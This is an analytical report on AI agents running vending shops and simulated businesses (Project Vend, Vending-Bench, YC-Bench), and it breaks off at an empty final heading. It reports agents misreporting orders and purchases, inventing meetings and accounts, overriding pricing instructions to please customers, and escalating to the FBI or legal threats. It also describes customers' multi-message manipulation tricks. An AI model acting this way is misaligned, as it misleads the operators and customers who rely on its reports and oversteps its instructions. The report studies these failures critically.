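# Whether scaffolding, memory tools and manager agents make AI agents competent at running organizations

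## What do AI agents lack when they run a business, and what would count as fixing it?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop. Given a task and a list of tools, the model chooses one (to send an email or check the stock, say), sees the result and chooses again, until the task ends or somebody stops it. Since early 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, to test whether they can keep them running for weeks at a time. Most of the early agents did badly. They lost money, forgot orders and gave stock away. Developers responded by changing the model's instructions, software and notes, and sometimes the agent managing it, and some results improved. It is still unclear whether such changes make an agent competent or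 only hide weaknesses that return under pressure.

Whether AI agents can run a business matters for safety as well as commerce. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a simulated vending business, partly because an AI would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous. People who run such tests also worry that criminals will use money-making agents to finance themselves. If an AI system trying to cause great harm could not keep a small vending business solvent, its incompetence would give people some protection, but how much would depend on how easily someone could fix that incompetence.

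### The shop in Anthropic's office

The best-known trial took place in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company and Andon Labs, a small firm that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a shop there for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

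The experimenters told the agent in its standing instructions that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs employees would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The agent decided what to sell, at what price and when to reorder, and it could stock products other than snacks. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers over the office's Slack channels, and send email. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

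Claudius also had tools for keeping notes on things such as the shop's balance and projected cash flow. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a month of shop business would not fit. The model cannot use anything outside the window unless a tool brings it back. A memory tool is a store outside the window that the agent can write to and read from. The simplest kind, a scratchpad, is a page of free text.

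Developers use "scaffolding" to mean the prompt, the tools, the memory, any fixed procedures, and any other agents that work alongside the first agent. Claudius had some scaffolding from the start, but it had no software for tracking customers and orders, and no other agent checked its prices before it quoted them.

### A month of trading

The agent did parts of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When a customer suggested selling unusual goods by pre-order, it adopted the idea and announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees immediately tried to make it misbehave, and it refused orders for sensitive items, including methamphetamine, as TIME reported.

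The agent was much worse at trade. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, taking a Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that employees could get the same drink free from the fridge next to the shop.

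An employee jokingly asked the agent for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and colleagues joined in. The agent offered prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost. It ordered around 40, according to TIME, and sold most of them at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes, often by arguing that it was unfair for a colleague to have one when they didn't. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. For a time, it also told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment app. Researchers call this kind of invention a hallucination.

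On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that no Sarah worked there, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes from that day describe a meeting with security that never happened, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to think it was a person. After giving this explanation, the agent went back to normal work. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended.

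Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value over time and concluded that the business "did not succeed at making money". The steepest fall came from buying the metal cubes. TIME, which saw the research before publication, reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

It is harder to tell from that loss how far Claudius fell short of a person, because no human ran the same shop. Anthropic could only compare the agent with what one would expect of a human manager, and wrote that it fell short. Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that any adult could run a vending business like the one in their simulation. Most adults probably wouldn't sell the cubes below cost. But a sensible person might also have struggled to make much profit in this shop, which sold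 soft drinks beside a fridge full of free ones, paid for labour by the hour, and had customers who tried to swindle it for fun. The agent's particular mistakes are therefore better evidence of its shortcomings than the $200 loss, which also came from a single run of a single model.

### Four kinds of failure

Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to insufficient scaffolding. It suggested stronger prompts, better search, software for tracking customers and, in the longer term, training a model on business decisions. Which of these remedies helps depends on what went wrong.

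Sometimes the agent lacked a fact when it needed one. That was at least part of the problem with the cubes, for which it quoted a price without seeing the cost. Software can show it the cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) follow-up describes a second phase of the experiment in which the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock. Missing information may also explain the invented Venmo account, since a model without an account name can easily produce a plausible one. But the agent already had a search tool and quoted prices without using it, so better tools do little if an agent doesn't know when to use them.

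AI agents also lose track of commitments, such as customers' orders and changes in shop policy. An employee asked Claudius why it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that gave customers false information about their special orders. This could happen because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window, or because the agent failed to use a tool to check. Notes, reminders and order records are the obvious remedy, but they work only if the agent records events accurately and later reads the records. Claudius, for example, recorded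 a security meeting that never happened.

In other cases the agent had the relevant facts and drew the wrong conclusion, or none. The customer who complained about the Coke Zero told the agent everything it needed to see the problem. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Petersson described another case, from one of the real machines. An agent tried to buy five items at about $500 each, got an error because it had only about $1,600, and bought three instead, which left it with almost no money. More information would not have helped, but a better model might have, as might a rule against spending more than some share of the balance.

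AI agents are also too eager to please. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests, and Andon Labs saw the same habit in all its agents, some of which gave discounts against explicit instructions. The most expensive example came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. During a "Happy Hour" it had invented, it charged $1 for every $50 of store credit, and one customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Another ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. When someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost roughly $493,000 against $40 of revenue, and asked Andon Labs whether it should revise the orders.

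So the agent could do the calculation when someone prompted it to. Andon Labs found more generally that reminders of the profit goal, from its own staff or well-meaning customers, helped counteract the many exploitative requests. This is why people might add a manager agent, a second agent that sets goals for the first (the worker agent), reviews its work or approves its decisions. Anthropic tried one in the second phase. But a manager with the same tendency to please people may approve the same bad deals.

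The four kinds overlap. When Claudius brought back the discount codes, it may have forgotten its new policy, or remembered it and given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic's account does not make clear which. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a "no discounts" note would help an agent that forgets the policy but not one that reads the note and then makes an exception. The identity confusion does not fit any of the four well. Nobody has explained it, so it is unclear which piece of scaffolding would have prevented it.

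### Five tests for a fix

Even if the shop starts to make money after a developer adds better software or a manager, we would want to know five more things before calling the gap closed.

A fix should be judged by its worst runs as well as its average, because an owner with one shop gets only one run. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in their simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best on average, turned $500 into a mean of about $2,200, but its worst run ended at $476.

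Tests should also report results with cooperative customers separately from results with hostile ones. Andon Labs reported that people usually tried to trick its agents several times a day at every site. Its founders disagree about how realistic this is. Petersson argued in The Cognitive Revolution interview that customers who did not know an AI ran the machine would behave more like the polite ones in the simulation, while Backlund thought people would mess with any agent they could chat to. Backlund also said that Claude usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages but gave in every time someone built up a story over ten or more. A test that used only short attacks would therefore overstate how well the agent resists manipulation.

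The amount of human help is easy to overlook because some of it, such as restocking a fridge, is labour that any owner might hire. But when people stop a ruinous purchase, they are managing the business for the agent. Andon Labs staff approved large purchases themselves, and human reviewers blocked an email in which an agent asked MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms for a customer of its vending business. Andon Labs wrote that even with regular intervention of this kind, none of its agents had made a meaningful profit.

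Whether a fix carries over to a larger business is harder to test. Andon Labs picked vending because it is simple, and its seven machines together had sold only a little over $14,000 of goods. Backlund said that an ordinary program without AI could do the job passably by tracking what sells and sending an automated email. When the interviewer asked Petersson how he would make an agent perform well, he suggested reserving most of the machine's slots for repeat orders already known to sell and leaving the model a few to experiment with. That might well make money, but the gain would come more from the machine's setup than from the agent's ability, because the model would have very little to decide. A firm with employees, several sites and long contracts has far fewer decisions that anyone can settle in advance.

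The last consideration is how much time and money a fix takes. If a week of rewriting prompts is enough, almost anyone could soon have a competent agent, but if the fix requires a model trained specially for business, fewer people could make it and they would have to wait. Anthropic expected stronger prompts to help in the near term and special training to come later. It also pointed out that firms could adopt an AI manager that isn't perfect, as long as it is competitive with a person at a lower cost in some cases. That cost should include the wages of anyone who has to keep stepping in when it fails.

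## What changed when Anthropic's AI shopkeeper got business tools, procedures and a CEO?

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the office shop open after its first month and kept changing it through the rest of 2025. They gave Claudius newer models, new instructions, business software and a set procedure for quoting prices. They also added an AI boss and an AI colleague that designed merchandise. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then the business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", had two machines in San Francisco and had opened in New York and London.

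In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, the team says the second part of the experiment made "a modest amount of money". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results that shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. The chart combines all the locations, so a good week in San Francisco could hide a bad one in London.

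The shop may not have earned back its early losses, despite making profits late in the year. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money". Anthropic joked that it had expanded the business abroad before the shop could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

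### Software and a rule about quoting

The simplest remedy for selling below cost was the inventory system that showed Claudius what it had paid, so it no longer had to look up the figure. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the software blocked such sales.

Claudius also got customer relationship management (CRM) software, which sales departments use to record customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Graham told CBS News that a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had already committed to a discount. An agent with a complete record can check such a claim, though it may not do so.

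Claudius could now use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites and compare suppliers. It could set itself reminders and make forms to collect feedback. It could also use payment links to take a customer's money before ordering the goods, which protected the shop from people who asked for something expensive and then didn't pay. Anthropic still did not let it pay suppliers, so that it would always have to check with a human before buying anything.

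Anthropic then told Claudius when to use these tools. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. Previously it had tended to answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic date. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, and both became more realistic. Not every customer was happy with the prices. CBS News found a Slack message from an employee asking why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish.

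Anthropic ranks the procedure among its most effective changes and says it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. A checklist keeps employees from repeating others' mistakes. That is especially useful for an agent that goes back on its own policies, as Claudius had with the discount codes. The developers only had to write the lesson into the instructions once, and the agent would see it with every request.

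The procedure depended on the new tools, since telling an agent to research prices would have done little if it could not see them. It also works best when the agent can easily recognise the situation, such as a request for a new product. No step covered an employee's proposal to fix a price for January's onions in advance, and the agents went along with it until someone told them that American law bans such contracts.

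### Seymour Cash

The CEO was a manager agent named Seymour Cash. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, Petersson said Andon Labs added the agent to counter Claudius's eagerness to please and prompted it as strongly as possible to put profit first.

The CEO had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents also discussed strategy. Graham told CBS News that when a customer wanted to haggle, the agents negotiated with each other until they agreed on a price to offer.

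In one message that Anthropic published, the CEO praised Claudius for taking $408.75 that day, 208% of its target. The CEO then gave a third-quarter revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 (17.7% of the target), and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The percentage is right, but the gap should be $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more than the CEO stated. The error is small, but tracking the target was a large part of the CEO's job, and any spreadsheet would have done the subtraction correctly.

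The CEO's sales target was a stranger mistake, because it required one business to sell more in three months than all seven of Andon Labs' machines combined had sold by the end of August 2025.

The same message required the CEO's approval for every financial decision and forbade margins under 50%. Yet the shop sold its own branded hats at a 50% loss, according to The Decoder's description of Anthropic's product chart. Either those sales came before the rule or the CEO did not enforce it.

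### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount costs the shop part of the price, while Anthropic counts a refund or credit as a total loss of revenue.

Whether the shop gained from giving fewer discounts and more refunds depends on how many of each it had been giving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had been giving 100 discounts of $4 and ten refunds of $20 a month. Cutting the discounts to 20 would save $320, but tripling the refunds would cost another $400, so the shop would be worse off. If it had started with five refunds, the extra refunds would cost only $200 and the shop would be better off. Anthropic published only the relative changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the shop gained.

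Some of the extra refunds may have had little to do with the CEO. The shop opened in two more cities, which would lead to more refunds even if it treated each customer as before, and Anthropic does not say whether it adjusted for sales. The payment links could also have increased refunds, because customers who pay in advance need their money back when the shop cannot find the goods.

The CEO denied over 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer but approved about eight times as many, so it refused about one request in nine.

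If the CEO had refused every kind of request at that rate, its refusals would have cut discounts by 11%, far less than the actual 80%. It may have refused mostly discounts and approved refunds and credits, which would fit the other figures. Claudius may also have requested fewer discounts once it needed approval, or offered fewer because of its new instructions. Anthropic does not break the requests down by type, so we can infer little from the 80% fall about how strict the CEO was.

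Backlund said on Latent Space that the CEO gradually stopped refusing Claudius's requests. The CEO was strict about margins at first, but Claudius would explain that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and the CEO would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view of whatever they were discussing. Petersson suspects that both were still helpful assistants despite their instructions. When they talked to each other for hours, their context windows filled with their own messages instead of outside information, and he thinks this made them revert to their trained behavior.

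Anthropic similarly explains that the CEO and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. In its video, the team calls the two roles "too similar". Anthropic also wrote that the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO, and that pressure from the CEO might even have hindered it.

The August report from Andon Labs supports the weaker half of that judgment. In one unnamed deployment, a CEO and two agents running daily operations had worked together for months without making a meaningful profit. Disobedience was not the problem, because the operations agents never tried to overrule or sidestep the CEO. A CEO was not enough to make the shop profitable, but that doesn't mean the CEO did harm. Finding out would have required running the same shop without one, a comparison researchers have since made with manager agents in controlled experiments.

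### All-night conversations

Claudius and the CEO also talked when they had no business to discuss. Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the CEO celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius agreed that this was the pinnacle of achievement and included 27 notes recording the journey in its list of successes.

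Petersson said on Latent Space that when Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by similarity, one whole group was religious and existential talk. These conversations cost money, because developers pay for the text a model processes. They also added useless material to the notes an agent relies on later.

A similar habit appeared during business hours. Andon Labs staff handled refunds by hand, and one day they did not respond for about half an hour while customers were asking for their money. The CEO at that deployment, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote to itself about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and created many meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that such language escalates as agents interact with themselves and one another, and that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently.

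The shop was probably not the cause, because Anthropic had already described a "spiritual bliss attractor state" in the safety documentation for its Claude 4 models. One of the Latent Space hosts recalled that in those tests, two copies of Claude were left to talk to each other. A manager and a worker that run on the same model and can message each other at any time are in nearly the same situation.

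Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly conversations with what it calls more aggressive prompting. It has not published the new prompt or said how many attempts it took. This fixed a symptom that anyone could see in the Slack channel the next morning, but it is harder to notice when a CEO agrees too readily to a refund.

By mid-2026 the shop was running on a newer Sonnet model, and the two agents divided the work differently. Backlund said the CEO now handled new projects, such as a plan to sell a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius was also less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need for a boss to check them.

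The CEO and Claudius still got in each other's way. The CEO once told Claudius not to buy an item because the CEO would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time, and reported the purchase directly below it. The CEO replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders.

### The merchandise agent

Anthropic was happier with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats, socks and other branded goods. Customers often asked for these, and making them requires different tools from stocking a fridge, such as one for placing an image on a physical object. Clothius took over this work, while Claudius kept selling food and drinks. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because the two agents' roles were clearly separated.

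This division worked better than the one between Claudius and the CEO, perhaps because Clothius and Claudius did different jobs and rarely needed to agree. The CEO had to judge requests that Claudius had already decided to support, usually from Claudius's own account of them. Adding a CEO therefore increased discussion without necessarily adding information.

But Clothius also had better goods to sell. Its most popular custom product, an Anthropic stress ball, earned a margin of over 40%, according to The Decoder. Employees could get a Coke Zero free from the fridge next door but not a stress ball, so the shop had more room to set its price. Claudius might have made money on stress balls too, but Anthropic does not report whether it tried.

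Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself instead of paying someone else. This was a sensible investment, but humans made it, and Anthropic does not say whether the shop's accounts include the machine's price.

Andon Labs also split Claudius into branches that handled separate conversations and shared a little memory. Backlund explained on Latent Space that a single agent might have ten Slack conversations open at once and had to jump between orders as messages came in. After the split, each branch could fill its context window with one customer's business, while the customer still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

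Handling many requests at once remains difficult for Andon Labs' agents. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested another of them, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for the attendees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The night before the conference, it rushed to order everything, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson conceded that the agent was very good at a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

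### What made the difference?

Anthropic calls Project Vend a free-form experiment, and almost everything about the shop changed between the bad months and the good ones. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic rewrote its instructions and added the software, the quoting procedure and the two new agents. The business also opened in new places, where customers had not spent months learning how to trick it. In San Francisco, employees began to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and Anthropic admits this helped reduce the discounts.

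Anthropic and Andon Labs made these changes at different times, so no single date separates "before" from "after". Andon Labs had already improved the tools by the time Anthropic published its first report in June 2025, and Anthropic says it kept adjusting the system throughout. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation, so the improvement cannot be due to either.

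The CEO was at work during the third quarter, but the unbroken run of profitable weeks began only in October, after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Anthropic does not say when the shop switched to the new model, and other changes may have taken effect around the same time, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the profits to the scaffolding alone. The Decoder nevertheless concluded that structure had contributed more to the profits than raw intelligence had. Anthropic ranked the procedures above the CEO, but did not try to separate the effects of either from those of the model upgrades.

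The early losses may also exaggerate the improvement. The shop would have looked better in later months as long as nobody started another craze like the one for metal cubes. Pooling the locations can reduce the number of losing weeks even if no shop has improved. If each site makes a small profit in an average week, combining several sites evens out their ups and downs. But pooling cannot turn an average loss into an average profit, so it does not explain the whole change since the spring.

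An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest fixed, would have given better evidence of what caused the improvement. Anthropic had machines in three cities, so it could have installed the CEO in one city and compared it with the others for a few months. It could also have put Sonnet 3.7 back in charge with all the new tools to measure how much of the improvement came from the model. Neither test would have been perfect, because offices differ and employees talk to one another, but both would have been better than comparing October with April.

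The evidence for the quoting procedure is stronger than for most of the other changes, because the improvement was in what the procedure targeted. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times, and both became more realistic. But a newer model might have quoted more carefully even without the rule, and Backlund's remark about the latest Sonnet suggests that newer models do. Anthropic reports no separate results for the CRM or the reminders.

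The comparison shows that an agent running on a 2025 model, with ordinary business software and people on call, can make a modest profit from a small shop, which Claudius could not do in its first month. Anthropic says the change mainly improved the agent's good-faith dealings with customers. It says some of its more hostile testers could still easily take advantage of the agent, and it gave the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters for a tougher trial.

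### The people behind the agents

Anthropic concedes that its three agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Much of this was physical work that an agent without a body cannot do, such as delivering goods and stacking shelves.

Humans also supervised the agents. CBS News reported in November 2025 that they reviewed Claudius's purchase requests and stepped in when it got stuck. Staff also helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers. In one case, they had to give the CEO its job back after Claudius announced that an employee had won it in a vote. Because a human approved every purchase, we can't tell from these accounts what Claudius would have bought on its own.

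The developers' own work is harder to count. When they noticed that Claudius was quoting carelessly, they wrote a procedure, and when they found the agents chatting at night, they wrote a stricter prompt. In an ordinary company, a manager or consultant would do this work, but neither Claudius nor the CEO did it. Another business could easily copy the finished instructions, but it would still need someone to notice new problems.

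Anthropic does not say whether the phase two profits account for the cost of staff time or of running the models. If they don't, a few hours of supervision a week could easily cost more than a small shop earns.

Petersson is more confident than Anthropic's report justifies. He told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well it had become a bit boring, and that he no longer thought humans could do much better. He runs the company that built it, and he offered no accounts or comparison with a human shopkeeper. Backlund said the agents could now buy from Amazon themselves by operating a computer, so they may have gained some independence since the December report. Neither founder said how often people still have to step in.

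## Do notes and other memory tools improve business results?

Claudius could take notes from its first day in the shop, and Anthropic later added reminders and customer records. We can't tell from the shop's results how much any of these helped, because almost everything else changed too. Simulations are better for this, since researchers can run the same business many times and change one thing. The results so far seem to conflict. In one simulated company, the three most profitable agents wrote far more notes than most of the others. In a large test of programming, research and document tasks, a notepad didn't help any of the ten models with the long tasks.

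### How an agent forgets

A language model retains nothing between calls, so before each step, the program that runs the agent sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, including emails, tool results and the model's own earlier messages. The program then adds the model's next action and its result to the record, which can eventually exceed the model's fixed context window.

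Developers measure both in tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent that works for several days will outgrow any fixed window. Developers can also set the limit below the model's maximum. Backlund and Petersson gave most of their agents only the latest 30,000 tokens, although the models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million.

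When the record gets too long, the program leaves out the oldest messages. For example, if a supplier emails its prices on day 3 and the program has dropped the email by day 50, the agent plans its next order without those prices.

A memory tool gives the agent somewhere to save the prices first, such as a scratchpad. With a key-value store, the agent saves "$1.95" under the label "Red Bull wholesale price" and uses that label to look it up later. A vector database lets the agent search by meaning. Software turns each saved text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "late deliveries" can then find a note about crisps that came three days after the promised date, even though the two share no words.

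Some programs summarise old messages automatically instead of dropping them. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate computers. The system condenses everything into a summary when space runs short, and uses notes to preserve individual items that the agent expects to need again, such as a spreadsheet total that has to go into a report.

Losing old text does less harm if the agent has already used it. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested coding agents by deleting parts of their record. When the researchers immediately cut half the text from tool results, one agent got stuck in a loop in 67 runs. When they waited before cutting, nine runs looped, compared with two to five when they deleted nothing.

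An agent can also look up some of what it forgets, such as its bank balance. But it can look up a promise to a customer only if a person or some software recorded it, as the customer-relationship software in Anthropic's shop did.

### The simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, was the first detailed look at what agents do with memory tools while running a business. It gave its agents a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database, all with unlimited space. The models it tested are now far out of date, and Andon Labs has since released a successor, Vending-Bench 2.

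The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds wholesalers through web searches and orders by email, and another language model writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. A second agent plays the person who stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

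The most common failure began when a supplier emailed an expected arrival date and, on the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had already come. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error, because the delivery came later that day. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

Many agents went off task. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened to sue a supplier that had in fact delivered, and over many daily emails it cut the notice period from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did so for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered. One running on Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but then it noticed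 the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived and went back to selling.

Better notes would probably not have prevented the misread deliveries. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and its context window took 51 days to fill on average. The agent almost certainly still had the supplier's email in context and misunderstood it.

Sonnet also made poor use of the notes it did write. Each day it saved a long summary of sales and stock, with a comment on whether the day had gone well, but it never reread these summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason, as it does for people. The one human who played the simulation used the scratchpad more sparingly, for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

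Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each. The agents with larger windows did worse. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to models' tendency to perform worse when they have more text to consider. The agents used their memory tools about equally often at every window size.

In this experiment, Backlund and Petersson varied only the amount of recent history given to the agents. Every agent kept all of its memory tools, and no ablation removed them, so the results do not show whether notes help.

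The researchers also checked whether agents fail when the context window fills up. For nine models, they compared the average day the window filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that growing inputs could not fully explain the decline, and in the abstract they go further and suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

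The correlation depends too heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro to support the stronger claim. That model stopped selling on day 25, although its context window took 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.

The higher figure would not prove that forgetting stops sales either, because both measurements count simulated days. A model that lets the days pass quickly will tend to score high on both, whatever happens to its memory.

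Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their context windows had filled, with Sonnet stopping an average of 51 days later. The input had stopped growing by then, so Backlund and Petersson reasonably take the delay as evidence that longer inputs were not to blame. But an agent begins to forget only when its window is full, so if forgetting played a part, we would expect a decline some weeks later. We would expect the same from any other problem that takes time to develop.

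### A startup with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a harder business, in which remembering past mistakes should help. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns people to them and pays salaries that rise with every completed contract. Repeated success with one client builds that client's trust, which reduces the work on later contracts by up to half.

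About a third of the clients are adversarial. After the agent accepts one of their jobs, the simulation at least triples the amount of work, and the team almost always misses the deadline. The agent then owes a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee. Because these clients offer attractive fees, the agent has to identify them by noticing that their jobs keep failing.

The agent sees only its last 20 turns. It has one scratchpad, and the program inserts all of it into the agent's instructions on every turn. This removes the problem Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with its unread summaries, because the agent doesn't have to retrieve its notes.

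He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, with $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models ended below their starting $200,000. They attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to the adversarial clients and call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. The top three models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one.

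Opus rewrote its notes about 34 times a run, and their subject changed as it learned. In the first ten turns or so, it worked out how long jobs really took. By turn 20 it had settled on doing one job at a time, and by turn 25 it had begun listing clients to avoid. After that, it tracked how often each client's jobs succeeded. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never wrote down any clients to avoid. Half the models accepted adversarial jobs more often than they would have by picking at random.

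Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote good notes too. On turn 7 of one run, it recorded a correct test for whether the team could finish a job: divide the work required by the team's hourly output, and check that the result is less than the hours left. It also added a rule to take one job at a time, but on turn 8 it accepted four without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven open jobs during that run, and 41% of its failed jobs would have succeeded if all eight employees had been working on them. Sonnet went bankrupt in two of its three runs. It also stopped updating its notes, which still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

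He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. Part of it may have a simpler cause, because they instructed every agent to run several jobs at once when possible. That contradicted Sonnet's own rule, and Sonnet followed the instructions. Opus came closer to keeping its own rule, with an average of two jobs open. The contradiction does not explain why Sonnet ignored its formula, though, since nothing in the instructions required it to take jobs that it could not finish.

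### Why the link between notes and profit proves little

He and colleagues never took the scratchpad away, so they could not see how Opus would have done without it. They found only that models which write more notes tend to earn more, and those models differ in many other ways. A careful model may take good notes and choose good contracts without one causing the other. Opus and GPT-5.4 averaged more than one inspection for every job they accepted, while several of the weaker models hardly inspected any. The top three models also issued three to four times as many commands as the bottom three. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano issued fewer than one command every ten turns, so they wrote few notes partly because they did very little at all.

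The link between note-writing and final funds also depends on the top three models. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.66. Among the other nine, it falls to about 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes a run and repeated the same four commands every turn, yet it averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt. Sonnet wrote about eight notes a run and lost almost half its starting money.

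The agents could identify dishonest clients without notes, because one command listed every client's past successes and failures, and the instructions advised agents to check it. Grok 4.20 had that command and had correctly warned in its scratchpad that it had only a month's money left. With six days of money remaining, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs had never succeeded.

Notes could still have helped Opus. Without a note, the agent has to request a client's history each time, see that the last three jobs failed, and conclude again that it should refuse the work. With "never accept work from this client" in its scratchpad, it sees that conclusion on every turn. This plausibly explains why the winners did well, and a run without the scratchpad would test it.

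He and colleagues tested longer histories on four models. Three did best with 30 turns in view instead of the original 20, and GPT-5.4 Mini more than doubled its final funds. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. All four did worse when the window grew past their best setting. More history is therefore an unreliable substitute for good notes, although the models still had the memory tool in this experiment, as they did in the one with GPT-4o mini.

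### What happens when researchers add memory

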